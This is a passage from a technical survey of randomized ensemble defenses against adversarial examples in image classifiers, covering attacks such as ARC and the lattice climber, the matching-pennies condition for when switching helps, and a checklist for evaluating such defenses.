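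The method is only as good as its best responses. A natural shortcut is to average the members into one model and attack that, but Perdomo and Singer show that this can be arbitrarily ineffective. Suppose a pool has ten equally likely linear members, and the attacker can move the input by a vector $(v_1,v_2)$ of length at most 1. One member has the score $100(v_1+0.5)$ and the other nine have the score $v_2+0.5$. A positive score is correct. The averaged score is

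$$10(v_1+0.5)+0.9(v_2+0.5),$$

so the best attack on it moves almost entirely along $v_1$, to about $(-0.996,-0.090)$. This fools the averaged model and the first member, but the other nine still have positive scores. The pool fails 10% of the time. Moving to $(-0.7,-0.7)$ would have fooled all ten. In a pool of 1,000 where the first member has the score $10{,}000(v_1+0.5)$ and the other 999 have the score $v_2+0.5$, the attack on the average would succeed 0.1% of the time instead of 100%.

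Averaging the cross-entropy losses fails differently here. The first member is so confident that its loss has almost no gradient, so it barely affects the attack, which fools only the other nine.

Perdomo and Singer use a loss that becomes zero as soon as a member is fooled. For linear members with two classes, this reverse hinge loss is $\max(m_i,0)$, and the attacker minimizes the weighted sum over all members. In the example, the attack first moves along $v_1$. Once the first member is fooled, it no longer contributes to the gradient, so the attack targets the other nine. If some allowed perturbation fools every linear member, PGD on this loss is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the minimum. The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks.

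They tested the method on five linear MNIST classifiers, each trained with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out, and on five pretrained ImageNet networks. Each test used 100 images. The ImageNet budget was a Euclidean length of 0.8, which is only about half a step per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Mean" is the average over the five members, and "best" is the accuracy of whichever member does best on each image.

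| Attack | MNIST, mean | MNIST, best | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single member | 80.0 | 100 | 70.2 | 99.0 |
| Attack on the averaged model | 31.4 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 55.0 |
| One best response to equal odds | 12.0 | 30.0 | 16.2 | 36.0 |
| Thirty rounds, PGD best responses | 34.6 | 52.0 | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| Thirty rounds, exact best responses | 13.4 | 16.8 | – | – |

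The mean is also the accuracy of a pool that picks each member with equal probability. A defender who tested the ImageNet pool only with attacks on single members would therefore report about 70% accuracy, when the true figure is at most 15%. One best response already achieves almost all of this reduction. Further rounds matter mainly if the defender could find out which perturbation the attacker will use and choose a member that resists it.

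The 10-point advantage over the attack on the averaged model may not come entirely from the better loss, since the two attacks also used different optimizers and probably different numbers of steps. On MNIST, the exact search reduced a randomly drawn model's accuracy to 12%, while thirty rounds with PGD reduced it to just under 35%, so PGD can miss much better perturbations even when the members are linear.

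### Does the difficulty of the best attack protect the defender?

An attacker can easily compute an exact best response to a few linear classifiers. Their boundaries divide the input space into regions where each classifier's answer is constant. The attacker finds the smallest perturbation that reaches each region, then picks the best region within the allowed perturbation size. Five two-class classifiers give at most 32 regions, but the number of label combinations doubles with each added classifier, reaching about a million for 20 classifiers and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Perdomo and Singer prove that the attacker needs only polynomial time if the number of linear classifiers stays constant as the input dimension grows.

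They also state that the problem is NP-hard if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some numbers in a list add up to a target $B$. Each number becomes the sampling probability of a classifier that uses one coordinate. The attacker can fool any subset of these classifiers, so finding a perturbation with an expected error of exactly $B$ solves the subset-sum problem.

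An attacker wants the highest error, not a specified one, so this proof doesn't quite establish that the most damaging attack is hard to find. In the pool that the proof constructs, a small increase in every coordinate fools all the classifiers at once. Meunier and colleagues address the attacker's problem with a short argument about linear classifiers whose boundaries all pass through the input, so that only the perturbation's direction matters. Finding the direction that fools the most classifiers is the same as finding a linear classifier that gets the most data points right, with each pool member's weight vector as a data point. That training problem is known to be NP-hard.

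The result gives a defender very little protection. It concerns the worst cases in very large pools, while most of the pools described so far have between two and 20 members. It also concerns finding the best possible perturbation, when an attacker may need only a good one. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the best perturbation against a single deep network either, yet Dbouk and Shanbhag note that it can make undefended networks misclassify every test image. Switching is useless exactly when one allowed perturbation fools every member, and if the members are linear, such a perturbation is easy to find.

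The hardness is also a problem for the defender, because it makes a failed attack on a large pool even weaker evidence of robustness.

### Testing a switching defense

A reasonable test follows from these results:

1. **Attack each member.** Run PGD with many small steps and several random starts, then test every perturbation on all the members. These attacks can find errors that an averaged attack misses.
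2. **Attack the pool.** Use the exact weighted gradient, and try averaging losses, probabilities and logits. Add a loss that ignores members already fooled, and an attack such as ARC, which works through the members one at a time.
3. **Score each perturbation exactly.** Run it through all $n$ members and add up the sampling probabilities of those that are still right. Don't estimate the result from a few random draws.
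4. **Keep the worst result for each input.** For a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ test inputs, report
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(a(x_j))=y_j].$$
Athalye and colleagues recommend this order, which avoids the overestimate that averaging over images can cause in MTDeep's figures.
5. **Look for signs of a weak attack.** Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget becomes very large, and black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones. A defense can pass such checks and still owe its apparent robustness to gradient masking, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.
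6. **Test the best single member equally hard.** Give it the same budget and the same effort, and again keep the worst result for each input.

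## Why did the standard test overrate a mixture of two models?

In 2020 Rafael Pinot, Raphael Ettedgui and colleagues reported in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a random draw between two networks was 13 percentage points more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network. They used the recommended test, an attack averaged over the two networks with the exact sampling probabilities. Two years later, two other groups found stronger attacks that erased the gain. The averaged attack follows a compromise between the two networks' gradients, and the way Pinot's group trained the second network made that compromise a poor one.

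### A game with a penalty

Pinot and colleagues began with a theoretical argument about a game in which the attacker's score is the adversarial risk minus a penalty $\lambda\Omega$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, $\Omega$ is the share of inputs that the attacker changes. They added the penalty because without it the attacker can push every input toward the decision boundary, even inputs that can't cross it, which leaves the defender with no better classifier to switch to.

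With the penalty, whatever fixed classifier the defender chooses, another classifier does better against the best attack on it. Suppose a classifier $f_1$ separates a positive class from a negative one. The best attack moves every input close enough to the boundary across it. This leaves no positive inputs in the strip just inside the positive region, so any input the defender finds there is probably negative. The best reply, $f_2$, therefore labels the strip negative and agrees with $f_1$ everywhere else. But $f_2$ has a new boundary, which the attacker can then target.

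The defender can instead draw $f_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $f_2$ otherwise. Negative inputs that the attacker pushes into the strip now fool only $f_1$, so these attacks fail some of the time. The draw also creates a weakness. Positive inputs just beyond the strip used to be safe, and the attacker can now push them into it, where $f_2$ gets them wrong. Such an attack works with probability $1-\alpha$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so it isn't worthwhile if $1-\alpha\le\lambda$. The theorem states that the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than $f_1$ whenever

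$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the defender must draw $f_1$ more than 90% of the time. Under an ordinary perturbation budget there is no penalty, so $\lambda=0$ and no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The change in risk can still be calculated from quantities in the proof. If $A$ is the share of inputs that the mixture newly protects in the strip and $B$ is the share that it newly exposes, the risk falls by $(1-\alpha)(A-B)$. Mixing in $f_2$ therefore helps if $A>B$ and hurts if $A<B$, which depends on the data.

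In the paper's illustration, mixing happens to help. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. With an equal mixture, six of the original eight attacks work only half the time, but three new attacks also work half the time, so the expected total is 6.5. With six new attacks instead of three, the total would have been eight, the same as for the original classifier.

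The theorem does not ensure that Pinot and colleagues' trained mixture performs at least as well as its first network, although they wrote that it does. This is because their experiments used fixed budgets and the second network only approximated the best reply.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

They turned the argument into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training:

1. Train a first network, $f_1$, with ordinary adversarial training.
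2. Run PGD against $f_1$ on the training images, and train a second network, $f_2$, on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Nobody attacks $f_2$ while it trains.
3. Try different sampling probabilities and keep the best. The main results used 0.8 for $f_1$ and 0.2 for $f_2$.

Both models in the mixture were large image networks with 28 layers. Under the averaged attack with a budget of 8/255, the mixture was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the mixture was 40% accurate, compared with 26% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only two or three points.

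Part of the 13-point gain came from the choice of baseline. The single network in the comparison was the version with the best clean accuracy, while the mixture used the version with the best accuracy under attack. According to the paper's supplement, that version scored 46% alone, so adding $f_2$ raised measured accuracy by nine points.

The test looked careful because Pinot and colleagues calculated the expectation over the draw exactly, used three random starts, and found that doubling the steps from 100 to 200 changed nothing. Accuracy also fell to zero as they raised the budget, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. But even a poor search direction can reach both boundaries if the budget is big enough, so this check is weak evidence that the search worked well at 8/255. Perdomo and Singer had published their warning about attacks on an averaged model a year earlier, but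 Pinot's group cited their paper only for its analysis of the game.

### Two linear models in a plane

Dbouk and Shanbhag traced the problem to the direction of the averaged step. In a two-dimensional example, the defender is equally likely to draw either of two linear models. Each model's boundary is a distance of 0.8 from the input, and the attacker may move the input a distance of 1. The models are equally steep, so the averaged step from the original input points halfway between the directions toward the two boundaries.

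If those directions are 120 degrees apart, each is 60 degrees from the averaged step. A full step then moves the input only $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$ toward each boundary. This fools neither model, so the measured accuracy is 100%. If the attacker targets only one model, the input moves a distance of 1 toward that model's boundary and crosses it. The input also moves away from the other boundary, so the other model still classifies it correctly, and the pool's expected accuracy is 50%.

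If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the averaged step moves the input $\cos 30^\circ\approx0.87$ toward each boundary and fools both models. A step aimed straight at one model's boundary moves the input only 0.5 toward the other, so it fools just one model. In this example, the averaged step fools both models up to an angle of about 74 degrees. At larger angles it fools neither, although the attacker can always fool one model by aiming straight at its boundary.

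Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a general version of this for linear models. At each step, the averaged attack does exactly what PGD would do against a single imaginary classifier with weights

$$\bar w=\sum_i\alpha_i c_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of member $i$ and $c_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its current loss. The defender never uses this imaginary classifier, and a perturbation that fools it may fool no member of the pool. In the extreme case that they use in their proof, the two models have opposite weights, so their gradients cancel. The attack never leaves its starting point, even though a perturbation half the size of the budget would be enough to reach either boundary.

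A random start can sometimes break such a tie. If the two models are steep enough, starting slightly to one side sends the attack toward the nearer boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried random starts on a mixture of two ResNet-20s, small image networks they had trained with Pinot's method. The attack became slightly weaker, with the mixture's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten restarts.

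This can happen because the attacker keeps the restart with the highest expected loss, which isn't always the one that causes the most errors. Suppose the defender draws $f_1$ with probability 0.9. A perturbation that fools only $f_2$, with a loss of 20 on that model, has an expected loss of at least 2. One that narrowly fools only $f_1$, with a loss of 1, may have an expected loss of about 0.9. The averaged attack keeps the first perturbation, which lowers the pool's accuracy on that image by 10 points instead of 90.

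### How ARC attacks one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a different attack, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). Against linear models with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Sort the members by sampling probability, with the likeliest first. Start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, calculate the distance $\zeta$ to its boundary and the direction $g$ that reaches the boundary fastest.
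3. Add a push of size $\beta$ in that direction to the current perturbation $\delta$, then rescale the sum to the full budget $\epsilon$.
4. Run the new perturbation through the whole pool. Keep it if it lowers the expected accuracy, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat until every member has had one turn.

The first member simply gets a full step in its own direction. For a later member whose boundary is within the budget, and with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, the push is

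$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta}\,\big|\zeta-g^\top\delta\big|+\rho.$$

Here $g^\top\delta$ is the distance that the current perturbation already covers toward the new boundary, and $\rho$ is a small extra amount that ensures the input crosses it. The push has to be larger when more of that distance remains, or when the boundary is close to the limit of the budget. It is always large enough to fool the new member, even after the rescaling.

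If the two models in the example are 45 degrees apart, a full step toward the first boundary covers 0.71 of the 0.8 needed for the second. ARC then adds a push of about 0.51 toward the second boundary. After rescaling, the perturbation covers 0.97 toward the first boundary and 0.87 toward the second, so it fools both models. At 120 degrees, the second push would fool the second model but no longer fool the first. Expected accuracy would stay at 50%, so ARC keeps the earlier perturbation.

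Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear models: if every member classifies an input correctly and some allowed perturbation would lower the pool's accuracy, ARC will find one that does. Such a perturbation must fool at least one member, so that member's boundary must lie within the budget. When ARC reaches that member, either an earlier step has already lowered the accuracy or the new step will. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ARC finds the most damaging perturbation.

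Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC approximates each network near the current input with a linear model. It then finds the nearest boundary between the predicted class and any other class, and takes a limited step. It goes through the whole pool this way many times, for example 20 times on CIFAR-10. The consistency proof no longer applies. Finding the nearest boundary is slow when there are many classes, so ARC has the option of checking only the four highest-scoring other classes. For one CIFAR-100 pool, this cut the running time from 50 minutes to under four and changed the measured accuracy only from 17.32% to 17.45%.

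### A check without a new attack

Simple arithmetic shows that something was wrong with the 61.10% result. The averaged attack had led Dbouk and Shanbhag to choose odds of about 0.9 for $f_1$, and PGD on $f_1$ alone reduces that network's accuracy to 45.66%. An attacker can submit those same perturbations to the pool. Even if $f_2$ classifies every one of them correctly, the pool's accuracy is at most

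$$0.9\times45.66\%+0.1\times100\%\approx51.1\%.$$

So the pool's robust accuracy could not have been 61%, which would be possible only if the defender drew $f_1$ less than about 72% of the time. The same calculation shows that the averaged attack was too weak against $f_1$. With $f_1$ drawn 90% of the time, the attack must have left $f_1$ correct on 57–68% of the images, far more than an attack that ignored $f_2$ would have.

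The check would not have shown that the original result was an overestimate. Pinot's mixture chose the first network with probability 0.8, and that network scored 46%, so the limit is about 57%, just above the reported 55%. A figure below the limit may still be a large overestimate, because an attacker may be able to fool $f_2$ with the same perturbation that fools the first network.

### What ARC did to the reported gains

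The table gives accuracies in percent for mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with Pinot's method. The limit comes from the calculation above and assumes odds of exactly 0.9 in every row. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Data and network | $f_1$ alone, PGD | Limit for the pool | Pool, averaged attack | Pool, ARC |
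|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 51.1 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 54.3 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02 | 54.1 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 56.6 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 56.7 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 58.2 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 30.1 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
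| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 31.9 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under the averaged attack, every pool scores about 9 to 15 points higher than its first network, and all of these figures are above the limit. Under ARC, every pool scores lower than $f_1$ did under PGD. The pattern was the same when Dbouk and Shanbhag limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but the difference between the two attacks was smaller, at 4 to 15 points.

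Comparing the last column with the first is slightly unfair to the pools, because ARC is also somewhat stronger than PGD against a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag report both figures for four of the first networks in the table. Under ARC, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 scores 42.36% alone, so the pool is behind by 1.7 points instead of 5. The pool is also behind by about one point on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet. On SVHN, however, the pool scores 52.01%, three points better than the single network's 49.01%. This gain may be real, or ARC may have been less effective against that pool, but it is much smaller than the 12-point gain under the averaged attack.

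The second network, $f_2$, correctly classifies most of the perturbations made against $f_1$ because it was trained on similar ones, but attacks aimed at $f_2$ itself reduce its accuracy to 0%. If an attacker could fool $f_1$ as often as PGD does and always fool $f_2$ at the same time, the mixture's accuracy would be only $0.9\times45.66\%\approx41.1\%$. ARC reduced the ResNet-20 mixture to 40.71%, and its results for the other four CIFAR-10 mixtures are also within two points of this estimate. Drawing $f_2$ a tenth of the time therefore seems to lose about a tenth of the first network's accuracy.

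Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the sampling probabilities for the ResNet-20 mixture. Under ARC, the best choice was to draw $f_1$ every time, which means not switching at all. When $f_1$ was drawn at least 80% of the time, even an attack on $f_1$ alone was stronger than any version of the averaged attack they tried. It made almost no difference whether the averaged attack used losses or logits.

The averaged attack was especially weak against these mixtures because one member was robust and the other was not. ARC was also stronger than the averaged attack against pools of ResNet-20s that had each received ordinary adversarial training, but by a fairly small margin. The margin was large again for some pools whose members were trained to fail on different perturbations.

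### An independent break

In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) broke the same defense with a much smaller change to the test. Pinot's attack averaged the two networks' logits, but the defense draws one network and returns its predicted class. Predicted classes are closer to probabilities than to logits, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the class probabilities instead.

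They trained a mixture of two nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that was 79.08% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy was 60.72% under Pinot's attack, which averages the two networks' logits, 54.60% under an attack on the first network alone, and 37.37% under an attack that averaged the networks' probabilities. As in the ResNet-20 experiment, attacking only the first network was more effective than averaging the logits. A single adversarially trained network of the same design was 45.08% accurate under PGD.

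Averaging probabilities probably helps the attack so much because it avoids wasting effort on $f_2$ once that network is fooled. Suppose the defense picks $f_1$ with probability 0.9 and $f_2$ with probability 0.1. $f_1$ still gives the right class a probability of 0.6, while $f_2$ is already fooled and gives it only 0.01. Suppose also that the scores of $f_2$ are ten times as steep, which is plausible because small changes fool it so easily. With two classes, $f_2$ then accounts for 73% of the gradient weight if the attacker averages losses, 53% if they average logits, and only 4% if they average probabilities. In the last case, nearly all of the next step goes toward fooling $f_1$.

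This doesn't make averaged probabilities a safe standard test. At 120 degrees in the two-model example, a step from the original input still goes halfway between the boundaries and fools neither model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designing robust ensembles was still "pretty much unsolved". RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, avoids the problem by excluding those that make random choices when they classify an input. Its organizers' reason, quoted by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, is that randomness often just hinders gradient attacks and adds little real protection.

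### The lattice climber attack

ARC has its own weakness, which appears when the two models in the plane are 60 degrees apart. A full step toward the first boundary covers 0.5 toward the second, so ARC adds a push of 1.55 toward the second, using the paper's setting of $\rho=0.05$. The rescaled perturbation covers 0.92 toward the second boundary but only 0.798 toward the first, just short of the 0.8 it needs. It now fools the second model but no longer fools the first, so ARC stops at 50% accuracy, while the averaged step fools both models. At 70 degrees, the new perturbation falls much further short, covering only 0.63 toward the first boundary.

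In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) proposed two properties that an attack on a pool should have. An effective attack finds a perturbation that increases the pool's error whenever one exists, which is essentially what Dbouk and Shanbhag call consistency. A maximal attack also never stops at fooling one set of members if an allowed perturbation would fool that whole set and at least one more. For linear models, the averaged attack has neither property, while ARC is effective but not maximal. When Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between two linear models from 0 to 180 degrees, each attack outperformed the other at some angles.

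They picture the attacker's options as a lattice, a diagram of the sets of members that a single perturbation can fool, with larger sets above smaller ones. ARC may stop on a low level. Their lattice climber attack goes up one level at a time. It finds a perturbation that fools one member, then looks for one that fools that member and a second, and so on. A member that can't be fooled together with the current set can't be fooled together with any larger set that contains it, so the attack doesn't need to try that member again.

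For two-class linear models, the attack is guaranteed to reach a maximal set under mild assumptions. The table compares the expected accuracy under each attack in the two-model example.

| Angle between the models | Averaged step | Full step toward one model | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60° | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 120° | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

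With more than two members, a maximal set may not be the best one. In one four-member lattice in the paper, a single perturbation can fool members 1, 2 and 3 together, members 1 and 4, or members 3 and 4. If each member is drawn a quarter of the time, an effective attack might fool only one of them, for an error rate of 25%. A maximal attack might fool only members 1 and 4, for 50%, because no perturbation fools those two and a third. The best attack fools members 1, 2 and 3, for 75%.

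Gnecco Heredia and colleagues settled for a maximal set because finding the best one is NP-hard, even when the members are linear.

The neural-network version of the attack isn't guaranteed to reach even a maximal set, but in experiments on synthetic and real data it was better than the averaged attack and ARC at fooling several members at once. The 40.71% that ARC measured for the ResNet-20 mixture is therefore also only an upper limit on the mixture's robust accuracy.

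## When does switching at random beat the best single model in the pool?

Switching at random between two models beats using the better one alone exactly when the share of matching-pennies inputs is larger than the difference between the models' adversarial risks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved this in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. The condition doesn't depend on any particular attack, but a defender needs a strong attack to check whether a pool meets it.

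### Two models and one input

A model is vulnerable on an input if some allowed perturbation makes it answer wrongly. This includes any input the model already gets wrong, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. The defender draws the first model with probability $\alpha$ and the second with probability $1-\alpha$. Every input falls into one of five situations.

| Situation | Share of inputs | Pool's chance of error |
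|---|---|---|
| Both models are vulnerable, but no perturbation fools both (matching pennies) | $p_1$ | the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ |
| One perturbation fools both | $p_2$ | 1 |
| Only the first model is vulnerable | $p_3$ | $\alpha$ |
| Only the second model is vulnerable | $p_4$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| Neither model is vulnerable | $p_5$ | 0 |

On a matching-pennies input, the attacker aims at whichever model the defender draws more often. The pool's adversarial risk is therefore

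$$\eta(\alpha)=p_1\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+p_2+p_3\,\alpha+p_4\,(1-\alpha).$$

Used alone, the first model has the risk $\eta_1=p_1+p_2+p_3$ and the second has $\eta_2=p_1+p_2+p_4$.

Suppose the first model is the better one, and the defender starts by using it every time. The defender then moves a small probability $s$ to the second model. The risk falls by $s\,p_1$ on the matching-pennies inputs and by $s\,p_3$ on the inputs where only the first model is vulnerable, but rises by $s\,p_4$ where only the second is. Since $p_4-p_3=\eta_2-\eta_1$, the total risk falls by

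$$s\,\big(p_1-(\eta_2-\eta_1)\big).$$

This is a reduction only if $p_1>\eta_2-\eta_1$. If so, every further shift helps by the same amount until the odds are equal. Beyond that point, the attacker aims at the second model on the matching-pennies inputs, and the risk starts to rise. The best odds are then one half each, and the pool's risk is

$$\eta\big(\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-p_1).$$

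For example, suppose the two models have risks of 0.50 and 0.55, and 20% of inputs are matching-pennies inputs. That share exceeds the 0.05 difference between the risks, so switching helps, and at equal odds the pool's risk is $\tfrac12(0.50+0.55-0.20)=0.425$. With 3% matching-pennies inputs, equal odds give a risk of 0.51, which is worse than the first model alone. No other odds would help, because every draw of the second model adds more risk than it removes. The break-even share is 5%, and above it, switching at equal odds reduces the risk below the first model's by half of the excess.

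The defender therefore never needs odds such as 70 to 30. If the share equals the difference in risk, choosing the better model with any probability from one half to one works equally well, so switching does not beat always using that model. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that Vorobeychik and Li had found a similar rule for a different problem, in which the attacker tries to copy a two-member pool.

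MTDeep's uneven odds don't follow this rule because they balance average accuracies over a whole test set, and those averages can have any value. In the two-model theorem, the attacker chooses a perturbation for each input, and on a matching-pennies input the best choice depends only on which model the defender is more likely to use.

The theorem holds for any two classifiers, including deep networks, for any closed and bounded set of perturbations, and for any number of classes. Much of the theory of randomized defenses covers only two classes, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

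A related effect occurs in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favorable decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives an example with two threshold classifiers that a person can't fool at the same time. Someone who should be rejected has to pick one to fool, so they get accepted half the time if the classifier is chosen at random with equal probability.

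### The matching-penny gap

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) extended the condition to pools of any size in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. For a given input, let $V$ be the total sampling probability of the vulnerable members, and let $J$ be the largest total probability of members that a single allowed perturbation can fool. The matching-penny gap is $V-J$. If three equally likely members are all vulnerable, and a perturbation can fool any two of them but not all three, the gap is $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$.

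An attacker who chooses the best perturbation makes the pool fail with probability $J$. Averaged over all inputs, $V$ is the weighted average of the members' own risks. The pool's risk is therefore

$$\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\eta_i-\mathbb{E}[V-J].$$

The pool's risk is the average risk of its members minus the expected gap. Switching therefore beats the best member exactly when the expected gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk.

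The two-model example fits this identity. At equal odds, the average risk is 0.525 and the gap on each matching-pennies input is 0.5. A 20% share of these inputs therefore gives an expected gap of 0.10 and a pool risk of 0.425, while a 3% share gives an expected gap of 0.015 and a pool risk of 0.51. The identity also holds when the odds aren't optimal. If the defender draws the better model 70% of the time, the average risk falls to 0.515, but the gap on each matching-pennies input falls to 0.3. With a 20% share, the pool's risk is then $0.515-0.06=0.455$.

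A pool can have no matching-pennies gap even when its members give different answers. Suppose two spam filters compute the same score and differ only in the threshold above which they block a message. Any change that gets a spam message past the stricter filter also gets it past the more lenient one. If both filters are vulnerable on a message, a single change can therefore fool both, so choosing a threshold at random can't beat the better fixed threshold. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this for classifiers with parallel boundaries in general.

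They also describe the opposite extreme, with a single input and a pool of linear classifiers. Each classifier's boundary just touches the edge of the region the attacker can reach, at a different point for each classifier. Every classifier can be fooled, so each has a risk of 1 when used alone, but no perturbation fools more than one of them. The pool's risk is therefore $1/n$ with $n$ equally likely members, and zero with infinitely many.

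In theory, then, individually useless models can form a perfectly robust pool, but the example is very fragile. If the boundaries are spread evenly around the input in a plane and the attacker's budget grows by 10%, a single perturbation can fool about 14% of the classifiers.

### How common are matching-pennies inputs?

For a two-member pool with equal odds, a defender can calculate the share of matching-pennies inputs by doubling the pool's accuracy under attack and subtracting both members' accuracies under attack. The table applies this formula to pools that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained specifically for random switching. The attack budget was 8/255, and all numbers are percentages.

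| Data and network | First member | Second member | Pool | Difference in risk | Matching-pennies share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 41.18 | 44.38 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 44.56 | 48.32 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 46.48 | 50.51 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 18.22 | 19.13 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 22.90 | 24.96 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
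| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 22.26 | 25.37 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

All six pools meet the condition, but mainly because their members are almost equally robust. On CIFAR-10, matching-pennies inputs make up only about a tenth of the inputs on which the first network is vulnerable. On nearly all the others, one perturbation fools both networks. The pools therefore beat their better member by only about 1 to 2.5 points.

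The true shares may be even smaller. When an attack misses a perturbation that fools both models, it makes an ordinary input look like a matching-pennies input. In the earlier example with a 3% share, suppose the attack misses such perturbations on another 5% of inputs. The measured share is then 8%, and the measured risk is 0.485 instead of 0.51, so switching appears to beat the best single model when it actually does worse.

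Another of Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments shows that the measured advantage of random switching depends on the attack. They adversarially trained five ResNet-20s independently and drew each with equal probability. Alone, the networks averaged 42.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pool scored 49.3% under an averaged attack, 46.7% under the original ARC, and 45.8% under a version of ARC that visits the members in random order. The pool's estimated advantage over the single-network average thus fell from 7.2 points to 4.7 and then to 3.7. The table above uses the strongest of these attacks, but a stronger one could further reduce the shares it reports.

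### What can a larger pool achieve?

Sometimes a defender knows only each model's own risk and has no idea which models an attacker can fool together. Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out what those risks alone imply. If the members are in order from the least to the most vulnerable, so that $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_n$, then for any odds

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\ \le\ \eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)\ \le\ \eta_n.$$

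For models with risks of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the values of $\eta_k/k$ are 0.50, 0.275 and 0.20. The pool's risk stays between 0.20 and 0.60 for any choice of switching probabilities.

The pool reaches the floor of 0.20 if no perturbation fools more than one model and the models' vulnerable inputs overlap as much as their different risks allow. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, the pool then fails a third of the time on the 60% of inputs where the third model is vulnerable, which gives the 0.20. If the models were vulnerable on different inputs instead, more inputs would be at risk and the pool's risk would be higher.

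Adding a fourth model with a risk of 0.90 wouldn't lower the floor, since $0.90/4=0.225$. Dbouk and Shanbhag turn this into a rule of thumb for training models one after another: the risk of model $m+1$ should be at most $1+1/m$ times the risk of model $m$. The second model may therefore have up to twice the first one's risk, and the sixth up to 1.2 times the fifth's.

The rule is a strict requirement for the second model. The matching-pennies share $p_1$ can't exceed $\eta_1$, because the first model has to be vulnerable on all of those inputs. A gain requires $p_1>\eta_2-\eta_1$, so it is impossible once $\eta_2$ reaches $2\eta_1$. In larger pools, a model that breaks the rule may still help.

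The gap identity also gives a tighter upper bound on the pool's risk than $\eta_n$, because that risk can never exceed the weighted average of the members' risks. In the three-model example, choosing each model with equal probability guarantees a risk of at most 0.55. If all members are equally robust, the average equals the best member's risk, so switching can't do worse than the best member, and it does better whenever the gap is nonzero.

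In practice, the pool's risk stays far above the floor. The five independently trained ResNet-20s each had a risk of about 58%, which puts the floor at 11.6%, but their measured risk as a pool was 54.2%.

### Choosing odds for three or more models

With three models, a defender has to check ten sets of odds:

- one model every time (three options);
- two models with probability one half each (three options);
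- one model half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each (three options);
- all three with probability one third each.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of these ten sets of odds is always optimal. The pool's risk is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the attacker's best choice changes on some inputs. Creases occur where two models are equally likely, or where one model is as likely as the other two together. The risk is lowest at a corner of one of the pieces, and the ten sets of odds are the only corners.

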